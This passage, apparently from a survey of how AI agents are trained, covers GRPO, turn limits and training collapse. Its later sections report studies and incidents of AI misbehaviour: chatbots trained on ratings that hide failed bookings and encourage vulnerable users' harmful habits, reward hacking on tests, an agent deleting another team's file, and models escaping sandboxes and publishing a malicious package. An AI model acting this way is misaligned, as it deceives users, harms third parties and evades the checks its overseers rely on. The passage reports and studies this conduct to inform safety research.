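|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 / 0.3 | 46.6 / 23.0 | 55.5 / 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.7 / 13.3 | not used | 68.5 / 36.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1 / 16.1 | not used | 68.6 / 40.3 |

The two larger models already found some of the right code, so Sutawika and colleagues trained them directly with a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. The smallest model almost never did, so reinforcement learning alone would have given it little to learn from. The researchers had the trained 14B model attempt 7,700 tasks, kept the roughly 4,000 runs that named exactly the right locations, and trained the smallest model on those. This produced over four-fifths of its final improvement in finding the right files, and reinforcement learning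 on only 800 more tasks produced the rest.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to submit an answer before running out of turns. GPT-5 scored 3.2 on files because it often used up its turns without submitting. It scored 78.2 when it received a reminder before the last turn. Early in the project, the 14B model's training collapsed for a similar reason. Sutawika and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for finishing in exactly four turns, the limit for that model.

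Better search helped a weak repair agent more than a strong one. When Qwen3-4B received the 14B model's suggested locations along with the issue, it fixed 17.2% of the Verified tasks, up from 13.4%. With the same suggestions, Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 45.2% to 46.0%, or four more tasks. It fixed 52.0% when given the true locations.

A warm-up can also help larger models. *NINJA* (2026), which trains agents for the same search problem, reports that models with 14 and 30 billion parameters did well when trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and that this combination beat reinforcement learning alone. Before the warm-up, the model sometimes broke the required output format or made tool calls that failed to run. CodeScout's agents had simpler tools and a structured form for submitting answers, which may be why its 14B model did not need a warm-up.

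### How laboratories order the stages

Recent reports on open-weight models mostly describe training that starts with imitation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by three stages of reinforcement learning: one with checkable rewards across 21 environments, one on software engineering, and one with human feedback. The supervised stage had two parts. The first weighted every token equally, so long outputs dominated the loss and the model got worse at giving short answers to long inputs. The second gave each conversation equal weight to correct this. *WEFT* also starts with filtered imitation but applies the filter turn by turn. When the stronger model, Kimi K3, gets a turn wrong, *WEFT* keeps the earlier turns and retries that one up to three times.

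*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds on-policy distillation as a final stage. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks, with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. A single new model then generates its own outputs, and training moves its probabilities towards those that the experts would have assigned. Like DAgger, this avoids the covariate shift of ordinary imitation.

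*K2-Horizon* seems to reverse the order. Its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, went through 4.7 days of reinforcement learning and then 8.6 days of supervised fine-tuning. The institute used a version of GRPO to train five experts in fields such as search and tool use, and merged their weights into one model. It then used demonstrations to fix the remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty with unfamiliar agent programs. But the model's earlier training to predict text had already included agent runs, so its reinforcement learning did not start without demonstrations either.

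Some of the demonstration data was only loosely filtered. The pipeline that processed 30 public datasets accepted 16.6 million examples after checking their structure and format, but not whether their content was correct. Slinko and colleagues' results with failed runs suggest that loose filtering may do less harm than expected, at least when a capable model produced the data.

The reinforcement learning needed stricter checks. If a sandbox crashes during a run that would have passed, GRPO penalises good work. In a group of eight runs where four should have passed, a crash that makes one of them fail changes its advantage from +1 to about −0.77. *K2-Horizon* therefore drops the whole group when any run crashes. Keeping the other runs would bias the comparison, because long runs with many tool calls are more likely to crash.

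Extensive training on long tasks made two of the smaller K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, prone to repeating themselves in loops. The institute therefore finished their training with a brief round of preference optimisation, using pairs built from the models' own looping outputs.

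## What reinforcement learning changes in an agent, turn by turn

Most of the results so far are success rates under a single limit on turns. These rates do not show whether an agent succeeded by getting most turns right or by making many mistakes and repairing them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after online reinforcement learning to find out which of these it improves. The trained agents were better at repairing mistakes, but in ordinary situations their next actions were no better than before training, and slightly worse on average.

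### Attempts and turns

Zhu and colleagues measure success with Pass@(K,T), a metric from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. It is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most $T$ turns. To estimate it, they make $n$ attempts at a task, count the $c$ that succeed within $T$ turns, and calculate the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include a success:

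$$\mathrm{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and $K$ is 4, the estimate is 79%.

To see why $T$ matters, suppose agent A writes a correct program on its first turn 40% of the time. If it fails, it has a 10% chance of fixing the program on each later turn. Agent B is right first time only 30% of the time but has a 20% chance of a fix on each later turn. After $T$ turns, A has still failed with probability $0.6 \times 0.9^{T-1}$ and B with probability $0.7 \times 0.8^{T-1}$. Their success rates, in per cent, are:

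| Turns allowed | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | A, two attempts | B, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 64 | 51 |
| 2 | 46 | 44 | 71 | 69 |
| 3 | 51 | 55 | 76 | 80 |
| 10 | 77 | 91 | 95 | 99 |

B leads by 14 points with ten turns but trails with one or two. A second attempt raises both scores without changing which is higher. Scores for more than one attempt overstate how well the agents would do in practice, because someone would have to work out which attempt succeeded.

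### The lead depends on the turn limit

Zhu and colleagues used four main environments. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the unit-test results and can revise it, for up to 10 turns. In InterCode-SQL, the agent queries a database, also for up to 10 turns. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests the use of software tools over up to 24 turns. In FrozenLake, the agent has up to 70 moves to reach a goal on a grid.

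They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using 16 attempts per task and a reward only for final success, without an imitation stage first. The prompt states the turn limit and how many turns remain. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, first with a quarter of the turns and then with all of them:

| Environment and model | Quarter, untrained | Quarter, GRPO | All, untrained | All, GRPO |
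|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| FrozenLake, 8B | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BFCL, 4B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| BFCL, 8B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

GRPO led in every row, by 4 to 20 points, when agents had all their turns, but in none when they had a quarter of them. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task with one submission, and the largest loss, 11.3 points, was on DeepCoder-MT. The turn limit had the same effect with two other 8-billion-parameter models and on a further benchmark. All of these models are small, and larger ones that make fewer mistakes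 may behave differently.

Part of the loss may come from the prompt. The GRPO agents had trained only with the full turn limit, never with an instruction to finish in three turns.

Turn limits affect scores on other benchmarks too. On *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents in 3D scenes, raising the limit from 10 to 150 steps added 12.0 to 27.7 points and changed the agents' ranking. But in *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent without past experience and two versions that learned from experience kept the same ranking at every limit tested. Extra turns also stop helping at some point. On the research tasks of *EpiBench* (2026), agents did better with 10 tool calls than with 5, but raising the limit from 10 to 15 hardly helped.

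The turn limit used in training can also shape agents trained by other methods. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web agents by online filtered imitation. With a limit of five turns, the agents learned quickly but stopped too early when they had more turns available. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that starting with a high limit led to unproductive actions and eventually to collapse, so its method raises the limit in stages.

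### Comparing actions from the same state

A trained agent reaches different states from an untrained one, so comparing their average actions would reflect both their skill and the states they were in. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected states from attempts by both versions of Qwen3-4B, half from each, and sampled 16 next actions from each version in every state. They could score single actions reliably in only two environments. In DeepCoder-MT, the score is the share of unit tests that the new program passes. In FrozenLake, it is the exact value of the move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

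They also created states that follow a mistake. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT (%) | FrozenLake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's next action better, ordinary states | 46.8 | 42.8 |
| Trained model's next action better, after an error | 67.3 | 65.7 |
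| Task finished from an error state, trained | 38.5 | 51.3 |
| Task finished from an error state, untrained | 22.9 | 38.6 |

Relative to the untrained model, the trained model also did better late in an attempt than early on. The errors were artificial, and Zhu and colleagues call them proxies. But in a smaller test on BFCL, which used 191 failed tool calls the models had made themselves, the trained model corrected 41.4% of them on the next turn, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

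The same pattern developed during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score of single actions, measured on a fixed set of 512 states, fell by 0.097. One reason may be that GRPO's reward is the same whether the agent succeeds on turn 2 or turn 10. With ten turns available, submitting a rough program to see which tests fail can be a good strategy, but the step score counts it as a bad action. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that the agent's judgement got worse, though it does mean that its actions achieved less on average. FrozenLake's score has a different weakness. It assumes perfect play afterwards, whereas an agent that expects to make mistakes might sensibly choose a route where they do less harm.

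The results in *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) fit less well. According to a model judge, untrained Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps on BFCL and τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rate largely unchanged. The studies may disagree because they tested recovery from different sets of errors. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same errors, whereas Li and Cai measured how well each model recovered from its own, and the errors that remain after training may be the hardest to repair.

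Other researchers train agents directly to recover from errors. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) takes the model's failed tool calls, adds a diagnosis of the error and has the model continue from there several times. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points. *ReTerm* (2026) instead uses imitation, with about 10,000 filtered examples of a teacher model continuing from a student's failed attempt. Partial recovery may not help much. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors and found that agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

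### Plausible actions, improbable sequences

If single actions did not improve, the higher success rate of whole attempts needs another explanation. Zhu and colleagues looked for one in the probabilities that the untrained model gives to the trained model's behaviour on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with a limit of 50 turns. Under the untrained model, the trained model's actions had an average negative log-probability of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the untrained model's own actions. A typical action by the trained model is therefore about seven times less probable, which is a modest gap given how much actions vary. But if each of 20 actions is seven times less probable, the whole sequence is about $10^{17}$ times less probable.

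For whole attempts, they added up the log-ratio between the two models at every turn, counting the agent's reasoning as well as its commands:

$$\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{trained}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{untrained}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

This reached about 228 nats for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the untrained model's. Length doesn't explain the difference, because attempts of similar length still differed by 186 nats. So the untrained model could plausibly take each step but would almost never produce the whole sequence.

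The 228 nats are weaker evidence than they appear. A model's own attempts are almost certain to be more probable under that model than under another, and the sum depends on exact wording, even though the untrained model might solve the same task with a different sequence. The 26 nats are more informative. The untrained model's own attempts should average below zero, so a positive figure for its successful ones suggests that training raised the probability of useful behaviour the model already had.

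Giving a model many attempts at each task tests more directly what it can do. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts per task, and the trained models stayed ahead throughout. In Chaudhry's single-turn experiment, by contrast, GRPO did not extend the set of problems the model could solve. Reinforcement learning has more room to extend that set when tasks are long, because a model that can manage every step may still fail to complete the whole sequence in 128 tries.

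Zhai and colleagues found a smaller effect with Qwen2.5-7B on questions where the result of one search determines the next. In 64 attempts per question, the untrained model solved 77 of 100 questions at least once and the GRPO model solved 81. The GRPO model solved five questions that the untrained model missed and missed one that it solved, a difference that could easily be chance. A newly solved question is also not necessarily a new ability, because a model that solves a question 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Oddly, GRPO did not improve success on a single attempt, which is what it trains for. The untrained model scored 36.3% and the GRPO model 33.5%.

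Zhu and colleagues did not train agents with DPO or filtered imitation, so their results can't show which changes are specific to reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues offer a partial comparison by fine-tuning the same model on expert runs for the 200 questions used in GRPO training. This imitation model solved 73 of the 100 test questions, compared with 81 for the GRPO model, which missed one question that the imitation model solved. The imitation model's searches also became much less varied, with 14.7 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 before training and 45.5 after GRPO. However, the expert runs were built from the dataset's annotations, so filtered imitation, which uses the model's own successes, might narrow its behaviour less.

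### Tight limits and irreversible actions

An agent that relies on repairing mistakes is badly suited to work where mistakes can't be undone, such as transferring money or deleting records. Higher success on a benchmark that allows retries is weak evidence that each action is safe. Zhu and colleagues raise this as a deployment risk but did not test it, because the agent could still finish the task from the error states they studied.

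Rewards for single turns can help when they are accurate. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value kept performance steady across turn limits. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, also helped. With a quarter of the turns, the 4B model solved 38.4% of tasks after GiGPO training and 28.7% after GRPO. On BFCL, where nobody can compute an action's exact value, the corresponding figures were 3.4% for GiGPO and 2.5% for GRPO. PPO, whose critic also scores parts of an attempt, reached 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of each action weren't consistently good rewards either.

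Zhu and colleagues therefore propose BudgetMix, which keeps the reward but varies the turn limit during training. For each task, it draws a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt states the limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets a reward of 0. All 16 attempts at a task share the same limit, because otherwise GRPO would compare attempts that had ten turns with attempts that had one.

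BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of the full turn limit, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three-quarters. These averages cover three algorithms (GRPO, GiGPO and PPO), both model sizes and all four environments. With the full limit, BudgetMix still scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons, though usually by only a point or two. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns, the 8B model scored 45.5% after BudgetMix with GRPO, compared with 42.8% before any training and 31.5% after ordinary GRPO. The average turn limit during BudgetMix training is only slightly more than half the full limit, so the method shouldn't need more interaction than ordinary training.

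Some of the gain at tight limits probably comes from training with such limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because single actions also improved: on FrozenLake, the step score ended about 0.1 higher than under ordinary GRPO. BudgetMix has no special penalty for harmful actions, so it addresses short limits more directly than irreversible mistakes.

### When training collapses

Zhu and colleagues' agents kept improving at whole tasks even as their individual actions got worse. In other projects, task success collapsed during training. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters in four environments, including FrozenLake and WebShop. Training succeeded on WebShop, but in the simpler environments performance often rose at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the agents reasoned about the same problem in different ways,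 but later they repeated a few fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap" and think that training reinforces whatever reasoning happened to earn a reward, until the model no longer produces any other kind.

In a PPO run on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards across attempts dropped sharply at step 40, before the average reward began to fall at step 90. Wang and colleagues used this spread to choose training data. They had the agent make 16 attempts from each starting position and kept the positions where the rewards varied most, which excludes tasks that the agent always completes or always fails. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the data delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% avoided it. This filtering helped GRPO less than PPO.

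The follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), explains why uninformative attempts do harm. When all the attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, the reward has almost no effect on the update. The KL penalty and a bonus for varied output still push the model towards reasoning that would fit any task. The text can look varied even though it no longer depends on the problem. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a model trained only on the quarter of tasks with the most varied rewards reached 21.1% success, compared with 11.0% for one trained on the least varied quarter.

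Filtering raised PPO's best Sokoban score from 12.9% to 28.9%, but lowered GRPO's best FrozenLake score by 3 points. The amount of variation in rewards was similar across FrozenLake tasks, so it gave the filter little basis for choosing among them. Filtering also stopped helping when FrozenLake's moves were highly random, because the variation in rewards then mostly reflected luck.

*CIGPO* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 3-billion-parameter model began to break the required output format in every attempt during GRPO training. All the attempts then got the same score, so GRPO gave the model no way to recover. Adding a reward for each turn prevented this and raised the model's F1 score from 25.2 to 51.8.

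In runs of more than 75 tool-use turns, *Long-MDR* (2026) found that the model's choices could become too predictable while its reward was still well below what it could reach. Its method then returns to a checkpoint from before this happened and continues training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied output.

A model whose score collapses during training may still have the skill. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on BFCL until its score suddenly fell to almost zero. Training had made certain formatting markers far too probable. The model would open a tool call and immediately end its turn, but it still performed fairly well with a different tool-call format. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning made training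 much more stable, but the resulting models did worse on unfamiliar formats and content.

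## Training on approval: agents that learn to please or cheat the judge

An agent can learn to win approval without doing its job. This is harder for developers to notice than a training collapse because the score keeps rising. Model judges make mistakes and unit tests miss bugs, and an agent trained on their verdicts can learn to cause such errors. Similarly, a chatbot trained on human ratings can learn to flatter or deceive the raters, who also make mistakes.

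Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on user ratings to see how far they would go to win approval. Language models played all the users, so the results show what behaviour this training can produce, but not how often real users would encourage that behaviour.

### Four kinds of conversation

| Environment | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned | Turns |
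|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggles with a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the behaviour | 1 |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool has failed | To hide the failure | 2 |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks | 2 |
| Political questions | Asks about a topic in a way that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | 1 |

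Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in the role of the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The chatbot being trained was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Companies usually get a thumbs up or down on a single reply, but DPO needs pairs of replies. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label on each output. KTO uses DPO's log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, but compares each output with a baseline instead of with another output. In each round, the current model generated new conversations. They labelled the top sixteenth by rating as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, and continued training until the ratings stopped rising.

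The original model had safety training and mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In a therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot praised the plan and called it borrowing. In the booking task, when a booking failed, the user could not see the tool's error message. The chatbot sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through, sometimes questioned whether the trip was a good idea, and sometimes carried on as if it had never tried to book. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

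Some of the set-up is artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users in the action-advice setting who made the harmful choice then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase beyond its level in the shorter runs. The study is therefore stronger evidence about training on ratings than about long tasks.

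### How each method rewards a false confirmation

Suppose a chatbot handles the same failed booking eight times. In seven conversations it admits the error and the user gives it 3 out of 10. In the eighth it claims the booking succeeded and gets a 9.

Filtering for the highest-rated conversation selects the one containing the lie, and imitating it makes lying more likely. DPO can form seven pairs with unequal ratings, and the lie is the preferred reply in all seven. GRPO gives the lie an advantage of +2.65 and each honest reply −0.38. A reward model fitted to such comparisons would also score confirmations above apologies. None of these calculations takes into account whether the user has a booking.

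Williams and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of method matters little. In early experiments they used filtered imitation with fresh samples, fine-tuning the model only on its best-rated conversations. This produced similar behaviour to KTO, though more slowly and less reliably, perhaps partly because filtered imitation does not directly penalise the honest replies. They did not test PPO or GRPO with a learned reward model, but they cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and others, who found that RLHF could lead models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

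All three methods can reinforce only behaviour that appears in their data. But even if the model lies in only 1% of conversations, a batch of 160 conversations has an 80% chance of containing at least one lie. Once a round of training has made lying more common, the next round's samples contain more lies. A fixed dataset does not change between rounds, but training on it can still teach any deception that its labels favour.

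### When only 2% of users can be gamed

Most people who seek help with a gambling problem would presumably not give a therapist high ratings for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" ones, who gave high ratings for encouraging the problem, and others who preferred sound advice. The chatbot read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended on it too much.

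Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still advising the others properly. Some made-up ratings show why this is hard to notice. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 3, while everyone else rates good advice 8 and encouragement 2. A chatbot that advises everyone well averages 7.90, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. One that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02, the highest possible score. That is only 0.12 more than the chatbot that advises everyone well, and 98% of their conversations look the same.

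Even when the profiles did not mention gullibility and differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour, and did so faster. In another test, both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. When the opening messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did so easily in two, as more turns give an agent more chances to learn what kind of user it has.

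Standard tests missed most of this. Training often left scores unchanged on two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's on any of the three.

### Safety data and a second judge

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

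In the second defence, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations chosen for training and vetoed those in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The judge's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. It also let through many subtle nudges in action advice.

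The result in therapy talk is more surprising. The conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, but after training on them the chatbot still learned to give harmful replies consistently, apparently by generalising from borderline cases that the judge had accepted.

### Cheating learned from clean-labelled answers

A sharper test of filtering would start with data that contain no bad outputs. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) attempted this with simple programming problems in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Each problem came with several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass them all only by making an exception for the wrong case, and the researchers counted any program that did so as a hack.

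The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions with an added instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. They used a model judge and then inspected the data by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
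3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those examples without the added instruction, so the model learned to give the same answers to an ordinary prompt.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the added instruction in the training prompt, fine-tuning on the honest solutions reduced hacking, as one would expect.

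The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the code. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some examples, it considered a special case and then wrote an honest solution. The filter checked only the solutions, but fine-tuning also reinforced the reasoning.

The same 146 examples also raised hacking in GPT-4o. They lowered hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but every model hacked more than when the training prompt kept the instruction, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden similarities between a model and its own outputs. The researchers did not train on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly.

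This result is narrow. Ordinary filtered imitation trains on the same prompts that produced the attempts, and that version worked here. Azarbal and colleagues think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But developers sometimes generate data with a special prompt and then train without that prompt, to make the prompted behaviour permanent. A filter that checks only final answers may not be enough in that case.

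A more ordinary problem is that some cheating gets past the filter. Lu Wang and colleagues (2026) built Countdown-Code, an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or alter the program that checks the answer. They could verify the arithmetic separately, so they knew exactly which attempts involved cheating. They found that supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to cheat even when only a small fraction of the training attempts involved cheating. Imitation therefore doesn't protect against cheating if the stronger model that supplies the attempts sometimes cheats.

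### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Cheating on a programming test matters more if it makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic reported this effect from its production reinforcement learning in November 2025 and called it "natural emergent misalignment". *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested for the same effect and found that misaligned behaviour rose clearly when models began to exploit their reward, but not in models that never learned to do so.

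The most effective defence in that study was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to exploit the reward, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to do so. The idea is that a model is less likely to learn to cheat in general if the prompt permits the exploit during training.

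*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to instil that permission in advance by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents. The model then stated that exploiting rewards was compatible with good behaviour, and defended this view in debate. But the misalignment still spread, so the model's stated beliefs were a poor guide to how it would generalise.

Azarbal describes a related defence called recontextualisation. The model generates answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those answers with prompts that tolerate it. The experiment with clean labels did the reverse, generating answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking and training on them with one that did not. Both results suggest that training moves a model according to how its output differs from what the prompt would normally produce. On this account, a model becomes more honest when trained on honest answers to a prompt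 that permits cheating, and learns to think about special cases when trained on answers that discuss them in response to an ordinary prompt.

These defences need testing in many contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model may pass an ordinary evaluation but misbehave when a particular cue appears, much as the therapy chatbot misbehaved with gullible users.

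In July 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simplified simulation of that attack. None of the company's eight production models attacked the simulated platform, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the eight, so the additional training probably caused the difference.

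### How often current agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

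The table shows the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
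| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Cheating therefore remains a problem, though not in every model. The tracker can't show which training method is responsible, because it tests finished products that differ in size, data, safety training and much else. It doesn't compare versions of the same model trained separately by imitation, preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

The rates also depend on the tasks. Gray Swan had scored Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 equally, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different set of tempting tasks and found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These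 experiments were tentative and took only a few days, but if the effect is real, a model may cheat less when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

The company that made a model is no guarantee of good behaviour in every setting either. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI model in the same line took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tasks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its wider work on cyber evaluations, the institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the model that scans the transcripts may miss some cases.

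Other agents' behaviour can affect an agent as much as its training does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. No model's weights changed in these experiments, so an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often when it can read other agents' work.

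### Reckless pursuit of a task

An agent can also do harm while trying to complete its task as assigned. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

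In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

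Anthropic identified two problems: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Williams and colleagues had seen something similar on a small scale. When they let a trained therapy chatbot reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had not included such reasoning.

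Anthropic's evidence is mixed on whether reward taught Claude to reason this way. The company found biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning transcripts, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic found no single root cause. It suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. Like Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's assessment compares finished models and does not isolate the effect of any training method, so neither shows how imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning compare in risk.

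Anthropic also built simulations of the situation. The first results column shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious file or deceiving a person. The second shows attempts to break out of a sandbox during ordinary coding work.

| Model | Severely harmful action (%) | Attempted escape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
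| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

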